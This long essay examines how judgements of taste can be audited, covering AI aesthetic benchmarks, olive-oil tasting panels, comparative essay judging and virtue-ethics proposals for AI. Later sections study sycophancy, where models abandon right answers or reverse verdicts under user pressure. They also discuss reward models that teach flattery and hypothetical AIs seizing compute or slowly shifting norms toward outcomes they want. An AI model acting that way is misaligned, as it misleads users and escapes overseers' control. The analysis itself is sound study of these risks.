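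A beautiful image can also be wrong for its purpose. In one example from Hu, Dong and colleagues' *AesCanvas* (2026), a model recommends a mourning dress as festive evening wear because of its cut and fabric. Hu and colleagues wrote 301 cases to test whether models can judge if an image suits a particular use and audience. Claude Opus 5 got 91.7% right, up from 72.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Four models built to assess aesthetics answered "yes" far too often and all scored below 30%, although answering "no" every time would have been right in about 62% of the yes-or-no cases.

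Knowing what people wear to a funeral is an example of what Collins called collective tacit knowledge. General models seem to have learned much of this knowledge from their training data, but training on aesthetic scores and critiques didn't supply it. Hu and colleagues warn that a model can give the right answer without detecting the detail that makes it right.

Only one of these benchmarks directly tests choosing before the outcome is known, as an editor does when choosing among book outlines. Chen and colleagues describe *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) as taking decision points from engineering and research tasks and asking a model what to do next, without showing it what happened afterwards.

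### Research as a hard case

Research requires all three abilities, and people may have to wait years to learn whether they chose well. Two studies by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang showed that early judgements can mislead. In the first, which involved more than 100 language technology researchers, reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In the 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Once reviewers saw the finished work, their scores for the model's ideas fell much further than their scores for the human ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

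Those ideas came from models that are now old, but the result is a reason for caution about any experiment that evaluates proposals without carrying them out. That caution applies to Tong and colleagues' generator and to TIGER, because an idea can read well for reasons unrelated to whether it works.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents carry out research rather than only propose it. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. An additional run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly.

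Technical work is easier to separate from taste in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unpublished model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI cautions that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Where there is a proof, Lean can check whether the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether the theorem is important.

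In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the English mathematician G. H. Hardy gave an example of a result that is true and easy to check but not serious mathematics. Apart from numbers that read the same backwards, 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). Hardy thought this suited puzzle columns but had nothing in it to appeal to a mathematician. He held that a serious theorem connects significant mathematical ideas. By that standard, a model could produce a great many correct proofs without showing any taste.

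Some of the 722 manuscripts concern subjects that mathematicians have cared about for generations, such as the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. A correct new result there would be interesting, but people knew the subject was interesting long before the model worked on it. Evidence of the model's own taste would have to come from questions it chose itself. Mathematicians could read those questions without seeing the proofs or knowing who had asked them, and say which they would want answered. Over the following years, they could also see which results other mathematicians used.

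Citations could help measure that use, but only while people do most of the citing. The scientists whose citations trained Tong and colleagues' judge didn't know a model would learn from them. If models trained to win citations begin to write a large share of papers, they will also choose which papers to cite, and a high citation count may show little more than that one model rates another's work highly.

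## Can judgements of taste be audited?

A magazine owner who lacks his editor's taste still has to decide whether to rely on it. He can test her verdicts without judging any stories himself. He can give her some stories twice without telling her, to see whether her verdicts stay the same, and have a second editor judge the same stories to see whether the two agree. He can also swap the names on the cover letters to see whether her verdicts depend on who wrote the story. Finally, he can check that she read every story to the end, as the magazine promises its writers.

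She could pass all these checks and still be wrong. Suppose both editors learned their trade from the same person and share his bias toward stories with little plot. They would still agree with each other, ignore the names and read every page. To show they were mistaken, the owner would need another standard, such as which stories people still reread in ten years, and the editors could dispute that standard too.

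### How a panel decides that an oil is extra virgin

An oil sold in the EU as extra virgin must pass chemical tests and satisfy a panel of tasters. Olive oil is the only food for which EU law explicitly requires a sensory assessment, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Control systems for olive oil in the EU* (2026).

The procedure comes from the International Olive Council, an intergovernmental body in Madrid. Its *Guide for the Selection, Training and Quality Control* (2024) advises panel leaders to start, if they can, with two or three times as many candidates as they need. The leader lines up 12 glasses by the strength of one quality, such as rancidity, each usually 1.5 times as concentrated as the next. A candidate smells them all and leaves the room. The leader removes one glass and closes the gap, and the candidate comes back and tries to put the glass in its original place.

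Each candidate does this 16 times, with four glasses for each of four qualities. The score is the sum of the squared errors, so a glass two places out adds 4. Candidates fail if they misplace any glass by more than three places or score over 34. A candidate who was one place out every time would pass with a score of 16, but being two places out every time would give a failing score of 64.

Training then takes about 40 hours. Trainees taste reference oils whose qualities have assigned values, and the trainer calculates

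z = (trainee's mark − assigned value) / s,

where s reflects how much laboratories' results normally vary. If a trainee's average z is beyond 3 in either direction, the training continues. The guide calls this a test of "trueness", but the assigned values come from panels that have already tasted the oil. This is much like Hume's joint verdict of true judges, with an entrance examination added.

The International Olive Council's *Method for the Organoleptic Assessment of Virgin Olive Oil* (June 2024 revision) describes the tasting procedure. Between 8 and 12 tasters work silently in booths, with coded glasses warmed to 28°C. They should taste no more than 12 oils a day, whereas the California wine judges could face 150 wines. They mark how strongly they perceive fruitiness, bitterness, pungency and a list of defects, each on a 10-centimetre line on a profile sheet. They must report these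 sensations while "setting aside their personal tastes".

The panel leader takes the median mark for each quality. The oil's defect score is the median for the defect the panel perceived most strongly. An extra virgin oil needs a defect score of 0.0 and a fruitiness median above 0.0. A fruity oil with a defect score above 0.0 but no higher than 3.5 is graded virgin. The EU sets its own limits for each grade, but its requirement for extra virgin is the same.

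### A small panel result

Suppose that eight tasters give an oil these marks, listed from lowest to highest.

| Quality | Marks | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Fruitiness | 3.0, 3.4, 3.6, 4.0, 4.2, 4.5, 4.8, 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Rancidity | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Rancidity, if one more taster notices it | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.4 |

The oil is extra virgin if three tasters notice rancidity, and virgin if four do. But the panel leader also has to check how much the tasters vary, using

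CV = 100 × s* / median, where s* = 1.25 × IQR / (1.35 × √N).

N is the number of tasters, and IQR is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their marks. If the CV is above 20%, the panel has to taste the oil again in another session. For fruitiness, the IQR is 1.025, s* is about 0.34 and the CV is about 8%, which is within the limit. When four tasters notice rancidity, s* is again about 0.34, but the median is so small that the CV is 86%. The panel would have to repeat the tasting before the oil could lose its grade.

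The formula divides by the median, which is zero for defects in an extra virgin oil. The limit therefore applies only to fruitiness and doesn't measure how firmly the panel agrees that the oil has no defects. Each defect also has its own median, so if three tasters found the oil rancid, three others found it fusty and two found no fault, both medians would be zero. The oil would count as extra virgin although six of the eight had found a defect, unless the panel leader treated the marks as an anomaly and asked for the oil to be reassessed.

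### Appeals

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2105* (2022) requires member states to approve their olive oil tasting panels and review them every year. If a panel doesn't confirm the grade on the label, the seller can ask for assessments by two other approved panels. For oil produced in the EU, at least one of them must come from the country of production. Each panel tastes the oil in two separate sessions, and the two results must be statistically compatible. The oil keeps its grade only if both panels confirm it. Otherwise the seller pays for the extra tests.

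Suppose each panel independently has a 20% chance of wrongly failing a good oil. If sellers always appeal, the chance of a wrong final result falls to about 7%, since 0.2 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.072. Appeals help less with a borderline oil. If each panel is equally likely to pass or fail it, the chance that it loses its grade falls only from 50% to 37.5%.

### How often panels disagree

The European Court of Auditors reports that 93% of national authorities' chemical tests on olive oil show compliance, but only 68% of their sensory assessments do. A tasting panel may detect faults that chemical tests miss, so the gap isn't an error rate. Inspectors also deliberately sample risky products, so the figures don't represent what shoppers ordinarily buy. When the auditors bought 28 oils themselves without targeting risky ones, all but two complied.

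A better test is to send the same oil to several panels. In *Alignment and Proficiency of Virgin Olive Oil Sensory Panels*, Barbieri, Brkić Bubola and colleagues (2020) had six panels from six countries taste 334 commercial oils. For 289 of these (87%), at least four panels agreed on both the grade and the main quality that determined it. The panels then reassessed the other 45 with reference oils available, without being told what they had disagreed about, and only five remained unclassified. Agreement among four of six panels is a fairly weak standard, and panels that retrain on the same reference oils could also come to make the same mistake.

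The industry's own figures are worse. Olive Oil Times' *Study Links €1.1 B in Losses to Tasting-Panel Variability in Spain* describes a test in which the consultancy Vilcon sent coded samples to 28 approved laboratories. Panels downgraded seven of 33 oils that already had official extra virgin status. They almost always agreed about clean, very fruity oils, but nearly half of the individual assessments of borderline oils were downgrades. An earlier PricewaterhouseCoopers audit, commissioned by Spanish bottlers and exporters, found 30% variability between panels and one panel that graded the same sample differently on two occasions, Olive Oil Times reported.

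Vilcon put the cost to Spanish growers at €1.148 billion over ten years. That estimate depends on the original grades being right and the downgrades wrong, which is what the two sets of tasters disagree about. It also leaves out any money growers gained when panels were too generous.

Courts have to deal with this uncertainty. In Olive Oil Times' *Italian Court Quashes Lidl Italia Fine for Mislabeled Olive Oil*, the food-law expert Luca Bucchini says that a failed panel test alone may not be enough for authorities to win an important case.

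### What the oil panel can be right about

Most of the defects have physical causes. Rancid oil has oxidised, and fusty oil comes from olives that fermented in piles or from oil left on its sediment. An auditor could let a good oil oxidise and see whether the panel noticed, which would test the tasters as the key on its leather thong tested Sancho's kinsmen. The tasters use their trained palates to identify an oil's qualities, and the regulations set the rule for getting from those qualities to a verdict. The tasters therefore don't have to decide whether a trace of rancidity makes an oil worse.

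Chemical tests also need a further standard. The rules used to require at least 1,000 milligrams of sterols per kilogram, a minimum that helps to expose adulterated oil, but genuine oil from some olive varieties contains less. Olive Oil Times' *Olive Council Revises Standard to Recognize Coratina’s Natural Sterol Profile* reports that the minimum is now 800 for oil made only from Coratina olives, as it already was for two other varieties. People could correct the number because they had another way of knowing which oils were genuine.

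Auditing the panel doesn't stop producers from making oil that only just passes. The European Court of Auditors found that EU rules don't make clear whether a company may blend virgin oil into extra virgin and sell the result as extra virgin. The Italian authorities allow it. A blender could therefore add virgin oil until just before a typical panel would notice. After a few months in a warm shop, the oil might no longer qualify as extra virgin, even if the panel was accurate on the day it tasted it.

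### Comparing essays in pairs

Schools have a similar problem with essays, for which there is no reference sample with a known physical fault. Examiners usually mark against a rubric. An alternative is comparative judgement, which goes back to the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. Many teachers each read pairs of essays and choose the better one in each pair, and software turns their choices into a scale.

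The usual model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each essay has a positive strength q, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = q_A / (q_A + q_B).

If q = e^r, this is the formula developers use to train reward models. Suppose judges prefer A to B three times in four, and B to C two times in three. The odds are then 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the model predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, or a probability of about 86%, even if no one has compared them. This is why judges don't need to see every pair. A hundred essays make 4,950 pairs, but if each essay appears in 20 comparisons, 1,000 judgements are enough.

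The model also fails when preferences are circular. If judges prefer A to B for its argument, B to C for its style and C to A for its spelling, no set of strengths can reproduce all three preferences.

Researchers usually report a reliability of

1 − (average squared error of the scores / variance of the scores),

with the errors estimated from the model. San Verhavert and colleagues (2019) pooled 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 took about 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 took about 26 to 37. As with Amabile's panels, a high figure doesn't show that individual judges agree closely.

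The reliability figure can also mislead when software chooses the pairs. Some systems save time by pairing essays that seem close in quality from earlier judgements. Tom Bramley (2015), a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, showed in simulations that this inflates the figure, which could look respectable even when the judges chose at random. A safer check is to have two separate groups of teachers judge the same essays and see how well their scales agree.

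Teachers who agree well when comparing essays share a standard, but it might include neat handwriting or length. Marije Lesterhuis and colleagues (2018) asked teachers to explain their choices between argumentative essays, and the explanations mostly concerned argument and organisation. That is encouraging, although people don't always know what influenced their choices. An auditor could test the effect of handwriting by giving some judges a neat copy of an essay and others an untidy copy of the same text. Such an experiment couldn't determine how much spelling should matter relative to argument. A rubric sets that weight openly, though perhaps badly, whereas in comparative judgement the teachers set it collectively through their choices, without anyone having to say how.

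### Inspectors who inspect together

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, tested a different kind of audit in "Does Peer Review Work?" (2017). With the health department for Seattle and King County, he randomly assigned half of the food-safety inspectors to more than four months of peer review. Pairs of inspectors visited a restaurant together, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time, although they were applying the same written code.

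The department used the disagreements to identify the parts of the code that were hard to apply, and wrote guidance on those parts. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. Peer review had led inspectors to record 17% to 19% more violations, and it seemed to make them more consistent with one another. The county adopted peer review as standard practice.

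More violations don't necessarily mean more accurate inspections, since a lenient inspector might have copied a strict partner. But the inspectors could often check their judgements. If they disagreed about whether the chicken was too warm, they could take its temperature and compare it with the limit in the code. Two editors who discussed a story for an hour might also end up agreeing, but it would be much harder to tell whether either had learned anything.

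### "Beautiful" in England's planning rules

Councils in England must take the National Planning Policy Framework into account when they decide what people may build. In July 2021, after a government commission reported on beauty in building, ministers added a call for "beautiful" places to the framework. In December 2023 they added more references to beauty, including one in the title of the chapter on design. A new government proposed in July 2024 to remove the 2023 additions. It argued that beauty was subjective and hard to define, that the wording could lead to inconsistent decisions, and that the framework already required good design. In December 2024 it removed "beautiful" from the chapter title but kept some of the 2021 wording.

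An olive-oil taster reports what she perceives, and auditors of the oil system call that subjective, so subjectivity alone can't explain why the law keeps the tasting panel but has backed away from beauty. The difference is that nobody had built a way to audit planners' judgements of beauty. Planning officers take no test of their ability to perceive differences, they have no reference buildings with assigned values, and nobody can show them the same proposal twice under different codes. Residents may also reject the idea that trained judges should decide what is beautiful in their street, whereas few shoppers want to defend rancid oil.

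"Well-designed" is hardly easier to define than "beautiful", so the change may not have made decisions much more consistent. Councils can get consistency from design codes, which set requirements such as building heights and distance from the street. Anyone can check these by measuring, but a builder can meet all of them and still build an ugly house.

### Reasons that outsiders can follow

C. Thi Nguyen thinks that audits often push experts in this direction. In "Transparency Is Surveillance" (2022), he starts from a complaint by the philosopher Onora O'Neill that people who must explain themselves in public will invent acceptable reasons and hide their real ones. Nguyen argues that something worse can happen. Experts have reasons that only people with similar training can follow. If they must justify every decision to outsiders, the safest course is to make only those decisions that outsiders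 can understand. An honest expert may then stop using part of her expertise. (This differs from value capture, because she may still care about what she has stopped acting on.)

One of Nguyen's examples is rating charities by how little they spend on overheads. Donors can follow that number easily, but a charity sometimes does more good by spending money on better staff. He makes a similar argument about communities whose members share experiences that outsiders lack. They may have good reasons that they can't adequately explain in language the public understands.

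The oil panel is a small example of the pressure he describes. The International Olive Council tells panel leaders to turn away candidates who can't express themselves clearly. This rules out someone with a superb nose but a poor vocabulary, so the selection procedure favours what tasters can name.

The obvious reply is that experts who never have to explain themselves can hide bias, even from themselves. An editor who keeps publishing her friends may sincerely believe that their stories have a quality she can't put into words. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption. He thinks people lose expertise in exchange for this protection, but we can't tell from his argument how much is lost in any particular field.

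How much an audit harms an expert's judgement depends on what the auditors ask for. Hidden repeats and swapped names test her verdicts without asking for reasons, so she can keep using reasons that outsiders wouldn't understand. Ho's inspectors had to give reasons, but only to other inspectors. Nguyen's objection applies most strongly when an expert must satisfy people who can't follow her reasoning. Peers can follow it but may share her prejudices, which is a good reason to have outsiders run the blind tests.

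Blind tests work only when someone can separate the suspect cue from the work. Suppose the editor turns down nearly every story written in Nigerian Pidgin and says the sentences are clumsy. Swapping the authors' names would not test for bias against Pidgin, because the Pidgin is in the text itself. The owner could ask readers who grew up with Pidgin, and they might tell him the sentences are excellent. He would have to decide whose judgement to trust, even though he can't tell good Pidgin prose from bad himself.

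## Does commitment to a craft keep an agent consistent under pressure?

An owner who can't judge Pidgin prose himself may be tempted to trust whichever reader holds out longest in an argument. Alberto Romero defends a similar view in a November 2026 essay for The Algorithmic Bridge. He thinks the measure of good taste in a judgement is "how well it withstands conflict", rather than how strongly someone first states it.

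He says AI models have no taste by that measure, because a model that prefers spring with one user and autumn with another has no preference between them. He sent the essay to Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, which quickly found five flaws in it. When he replied with "arguments and vibes", the model conceded all five points.

Romero writes that AI will never develop taste, but his reasons are commercial. A chatbot has to please people of every taste, and one that tells a man his favourite film is bad may lose a customer. Romero doesn't think machines are intrinsically incapable of taste, so his argument supports only the weaker conclusion that companies won't sell a model that has it. One reader replied that he had given the formula for building such a model, which is to let it be opinionated.

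His test of Fable doesn't show whether the model gave way to pressure. He says its criticisms couldn't survive the slightest scrutiny, and if so, it was right to withdraw them. His human examples have the opposite problem. Tolstoy was impressively consistent, rereading Shakespeare's best plays many times and disliking them more as he aged, but he was wrong if the plays are as good as most readers think.

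### What happens when someone asks "are you sure?"

Researchers have mostly measured firmness on questions with right answers. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after a simple "are you sure?", and lost accuracy on average. That figure suggests that models give in easily, but it includes both good and bad reversals.

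Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted them separately. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and each then received the same challenge, which said the answer seemed wrong but gave no reason. The model could write a reply before giving its final answer. The table shows what happened when the model Qwen3-4B answered 1,000 questions with two limits on the length of that reply. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

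| | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 658 | 660 |
| Right answers abandoned | 55 | 90 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 42 | 147 |
| Net change in right answers | −13 | +57 |

With more room to reason, the model abandoned more right answers but still did better overall. The loss of 13 in the first column could be chance, but the gain of 57 is much too large to be chance.

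Whether a challenge helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with full replies, that threshold is about 76%. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% would lose about 8 points, because it would have far more right answers to abandon.

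Some of the giving way was real, since even with full replies Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. Telling the model not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference when replies were short. Lee also altered the model's internal activations while it answered without reasoning. One setting cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. By Romero's measure the altered model would have better taste, though it had mostly become less likely to change any answer, right or wrong.

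Apologies don't reliably show that a model has changed its position either. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its full replies by conceding that the user had a point, but it abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. Fable's concession to Romero may therefore have been partly politeness. He could have checked by giving the essay to the model in a new conversation to see whether it made the same criticisms.

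### The same verdict to a different face

These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a question with four options is very different from a short story. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), which also used multiple-choice questions, warns that essays and dialogue might produce different behaviour. A few experiments on evaluations come closer to testing taste.

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models judged people's accounts of personal conflicts, both as detached evaluators and in replies to the people themselves. When replying, Claude cleared 27.7% of the people it had judged to be in the wrong as an evaluator, the lowest rate of any model in the experiment. It never blamed someone in a reply after clearing them as an evaluator. Tact could explain gentler wording in the replies, but not a reversed verdict, just as it wouldn't explain why an editor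 told the owner that a story was bad and then told its author it was good.

Users' descriptions of themselves may also influence a model. In one benchmark in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), users describe their background and beliefs, then ask the model which of two positions it supports on a topic such as politics or philosophy. The score is how often the model agrees with the user. Agreement alone doesn't show influence, because a model with fixed opinions would still agree with half the users if they were evenly split. A stricter test would ask the model each question twice, as users with opposite beliefs, and count how often its answer changed.

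Even when no user is involved, LLM judges can be swayed by cues that give them no reason to think better of the work. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reviews research in which judges' scores depended on the order and length of the answers. Judges also gave wrong mathematical solutions higher scores when shown a claim that a majority favoured those solutions.

### How to tell revising from giving way

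Changing a verdict can be consistent with good taste. Sibley's critic points things out to change people's minds, and a reader who could never be shown anything would be a bad reader. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, usefully distinguishes such changes from giving way. A model gives way when it reworks its reasoning because of a user's wrong claim, without checking the claim against the picture.

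Asking the model won't tell us which has happened. *Jagged Judges* (2026) cites research in which a model's surroundings systematically changed its output, but the model never mentioned them in its stated reasoning. A test should therefore vary the reasons and check whether the verdicts change.

Suppose a model compares pairs of stories and says which is better. The experimenter then disagrees, either without giving a reason, by falsely claiming that the model's favourite repeats an early scene in its last three pages, or by pointing out that same fault in a story that really has it. Here are invented results for three models, showing how many verdicts out of 100 each model changed.

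| | No reason | False reason | True reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that gives way | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Model that revises | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Stubborn model | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The important comparison is between the last two columns. A false reason puts as much social pressure on the model as a true one, so only the model's attention to the story can explain a large difference. The faults should be ones that have changed experienced editors' minds in blind readings, since a true but trivial complaint should change little.

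The first column is harder to interpret, because Lee's results suggest that a challenge without a reason can prompt a model to reconsider usefully. Stories have no answer key, but a researcher can test for this by running two conversations about the same pair, one starting with a record that the model chose story A and the other with a record that it chose B. The researcher then challenges both choices without giving a reason. A model that simply defers to the challenge will switch its choice in both conversations, and one that resists any challenge will keep its choice in both. A model that reconsiders should tend to end up with the same story in both conversations.

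### Goods that a cheat can't win

A judge could pass this test every day for a year and still end up with a different standard if the people who train or employ it kept rewarding something else. Defenders of craft often say that commitment to it protects against this. The fullest argument for that view comes from a tradition that the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre revived in *After Virtue* (1981).

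MacIntyre imagines a clever child who doesn't want to learn chess. An adult offers him sweets for playing each week, and more if he wins. As long as the child cares only about the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. In time he may start to value what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and competitive intensity. If he cheats then, he defeats only himself, because he can't get those things by cheating.

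The sweets are external goods, which people can also get in other ways. The skill is an internal good, available only through chess or games very like it. A practice, in MacIntyre's sense, is a shared activity with internal goods and its own standards of excellence. Architecture and farming are practices, but bricklaying and planting turnips are only skills that they use. A newcomer to a practice has to accept that its standards may show his judgement to be inadequate.

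There is reason to expect people who love their work to resist gaming the standards they are judged by. A writer who wants to be paid can exploit an editor's blind spots, but one who wants to write well has no reason to, because fooling the editor doesn't improve the writing. This protection depends on what the writer wants, though, and doesn't make the editor any harder to fool.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

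Peli Grietzer extends MacIntyre's idea to AI in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026). He asks what sort of agent would keep its values as it continued to learn, and uses research mathematics as his main example.

He starts from an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao, "What is good mathematics?" (2007). Tao lists many qualities that can make mathematics good, including elegance, rigour and clear exposition, and observes that good work may have some and lack others. He is struck that good mathematics in one sense "tends to beget more good mathematics in many of the other senses". His case study is Szemerédi's theorem, which guarantees evenly spaced runs of any length in every set that contains a large enough share of the whole numbers. Mathematicians found new proofs using tools from quite different fields, and Ben Green and Tao used the theorem to prove that the primes contain such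 runs too.

Grietzer argues that excellent mathematics is excellent partly because it builds on earlier excellent work and tends to lead to more. A mathematician who cares about the future of the subject therefore contributes to it by doing good mathematics rather than by bribing referees. He summarises this as "promote x x-ingly" and thinks the formula fits many other values, so that someone who cares about kindness, for example, tries to spread it kindly.

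The formula works only if the most excellent things a mathematician can do as a mathematician are also roughly the best ways to produce more excellent mathematics later. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition. It fails in his example of a billionaire who promises mathematics 100 billion dollars if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. The condition holds in general only if such cases are unusual.

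An agent committed to a craft wouldn't have fixed judgements of taste. Tao says that what counts as good mathematics in a field depends on the state of the field, so people should continually debate and update it. A committed mathematician might be bored in 2026 by a method she admired in 2016. Grietzer's argument is about whether she keeps caring about mathematics and serving it by mathematical means, so it gives little support to the claim that judgements of taste stay the same.

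### A utility function with two caps

In *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, a post from 2023, and again in the later essay, Grietzer states the formula in terms of utility, a number that stands for how strongly an agent favours an action. Each action has a rating for x-ness, such as how kind or how mathematically excellent it is. The utility of an action a is

U(a) = P(a) + F(a).

P depends on the x-ness of the action a, and F depends on the total x-ness the agent expects from its later actions if it does a. Both are capped, and F has the lower cap. He gives no numbers, so suppose the caps are 10 for P and 3 for F, and the agent is the magazine's editor.

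| What she prints | P, at most 10 | F, at most 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six best stories | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Five of them and a passable one by a famous novelist, who will bring in readers | 7 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| An issue of disguised advertising that pays for decades of fiction | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The editor accepts the small concession and refuses the large sacrifice. Even if the advertiser offers to fund the magazine for a thousand years, F cannot exceed 3, so the total stays at 5. An editor with no cap on F would take the money once the promised future was good enough. With these numbers, this editor would give up at most 1.5 points of present quality, because she already expects an F of 1.5 from printing the best stories and a promise can raise it only to 3.

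The caps limit how much she will sacrifice, but they don't forbid anything. Suppose that in a bad month her best honest option scores 3 now and 0.5 for the future, while a shameful one scores 1 and 3. The shameful option wins, 4 to 3.5. Because the small concession looks worthwhile each time, she might also make it every month and never print the six best stories again.

### Why the commitment might survive training

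Suppose a magazine editor pays for the fiction she publishes by printing celebrity gossip. Whenever sales rise, the gossip writers get more pages and more say in hiring, and after some years they run the magazine. If she had won readers with good stories instead, the same success would have brought her better writers and more practice at choosing them.

Grietzer gives the example of a government that sets up a secret police force to protect democracy and increases the force's budget whenever it reports another enemy. He thinks AI agents face the same danger, because reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever succeeded and to do similar things elsewhere. An agent that lies to make the world more honest gets better at lying. If it promotes honesty by honest means instead, success reinforces its honesty, so training and selection should help keep its values in place.

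His second argument is about error. When scientists try to spread their beliefs by publishing research, the research has to pass other scientists' scrutiny. If they used bribery and fraud instead, their mistakes would spread as easily as their discoveries. An agent that acts only through a practice has its view of what the practice needs checked in the same way.

Flattery is an awkward case for the first argument because flattering people is an effective way to promote flattery. A chatbot that flatters people gets high ratings, developers train it on those ratings, and users who enjoy being flattered come back. Grietzer can reply that his condition was only a necessary one, and he admits that some forms of "anti-excellence" also promote themselves. Excellence also goes with many separate qualities that people value, as in Tao's list, and flattery doesn't. I think this is a good answer to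 the charge that he can't tell flattery from excellence. But it also means that vices can have the stability he describes, so an agent's steady commitment is no evidence that it is committed to something good.

One commenter on the 2023 post called the idea meaningless or tautological. That seems wrong, since whether excellent acts lead to more excellent acts is a question of fact, and in the example of the billionaire's offer they don't.

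### Who supplies the rating?

The utility function requires a numerical score for x-ness. In an appendix to the later essay, Grietzer suggests training an agent with a reward model, probably built from a language model, that rates the agent's actions. These ratings are a learned proxy, and models trained on them tend to learn the reward model's errors along with its standard. If the reward model gives soothing replies high scores for kindness, the agent will learn to promote soothing, by soothing means, instead of kindness. The caps reduce what the agent would sacrifice for the future, but it still prefers whichever present action gets the highest rating.

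Commenters on a LessWrong post, *aligning to virtues*, make the same objection to virtues in general. One lists traditions that pursued a virtue until they lost its point, turning courage into recklessness or humility into self-flagellation. The same commenter fears that an agent could redescribe a situation to suit itself, for instance by deciding that an opponent's broken promise justifies aggression. Another replies that virtue means being honest, not looking honest. That is true, but a reward model can only reward the appearance of honesty.

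Grietzer replies that the concept must be natural enough for a model to generalise it correctly from examples, and that developers should improve the rating in rounds. The agent from one round provides the basis for the next reward model, and human experts check that each new model captures the concept better than the last. Errors that the experts don't notice can still build up from round to round, as they did in the joiner's copied chair legs, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators often missed such errors.

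A reader of the essay at The Gradient doubts that human practices suit machines, and asks what it would mean for a machine "to machine machinically". The reader also thinks it inconsistent to say that outside criteria degrade a practice and then impose human virtues on machines from outside. This is a fair challenge to Grietzer's claim that such values come naturally to AI. The objection matters less for a model that helps edit a magazine, because editing is a human practice, and human apprentices also start with other people's standards.

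### Where does doing mathematics stop?

An AI mathematician that serves mathematics only by mathematical means should have no interest in seizing power. But it needs computers to do mathematics, and Grietzer acknowledges that it is hard to say which actions count as doing mathematics. It is unclear whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, or whether an AI is doing so when it opens a programming tool, searches for papers or "harvests Earth for compute".

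He thinks practices have natural boundaries that plausibly exclude the last of these, though there may be more than one good place to draw them. He also proposes separate "support practices", which look after a practice's needs from outside, as a couples therapist supports a marriage. He then raises the objection that a therapist AI serving one couple on Mars might strip the Earth for resources to help them better. He thinks virtues that apply to every activity, such as kindness, honesty and respect, prevent this.

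Commitment to a craft is not enough on its own. Devotion to mathematics doesn't stop an agent from taking the planet's computers. The agent must also be kind enough not to take them, and someone must have trained it to be kind.

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that virtue-like motives would hold against a strong desire for some outcome in an AI whose motives are loosely modelled on human ones. If the AI wanted a certain future and also wanted to respect society's norms, it might gradually shift the norms until they allowed that future. He finds the virtue-like motive "squishy and slippery" compared with the desire for an outcome, though he adds that it might turn out fine. An AI mathematician that wanted more computing power could likewise persuade its colleagues, over many years, that acquiring computers is part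 of mathematics.

Because practices are supposed to develop, outsiders might not be able to tell corruption from progress. Grietzer's account offers a criterion. He holds that a practice's ultimate norms are partly what emerges from people's sincere attempts at excellence, so a new norm counts as development if people adopted it because of good work, and as corruption if they adopted it under pressure. The same distinction separates an agent that revises its standards from one that gives way, and it is just as hard to observe in a community.

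### Practices need money

MacIntyre thought that practices were always vulnerable to the institutions that sustain them. Chess needs clubs, medicine needs hospitals and physics needs laboratories, and no practice survives for long without such institutions. But institutions necessarily deal in external goods such as money, power and status, and their pursuit of these goods threatens the practice's ideals. He thought that a practice could resist only if its members had virtues such as justice, courage and truthfulness.

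Selection may not favour excellence. A magazine that prints better fiction survives only if enough people pay for it. Romero's account of chatbots describes the same conflict between quality and revenue. If a company earns more from a model that agrees with people, it will keep training the model to agree, and each round of training will weaken the model's commitment to candour.

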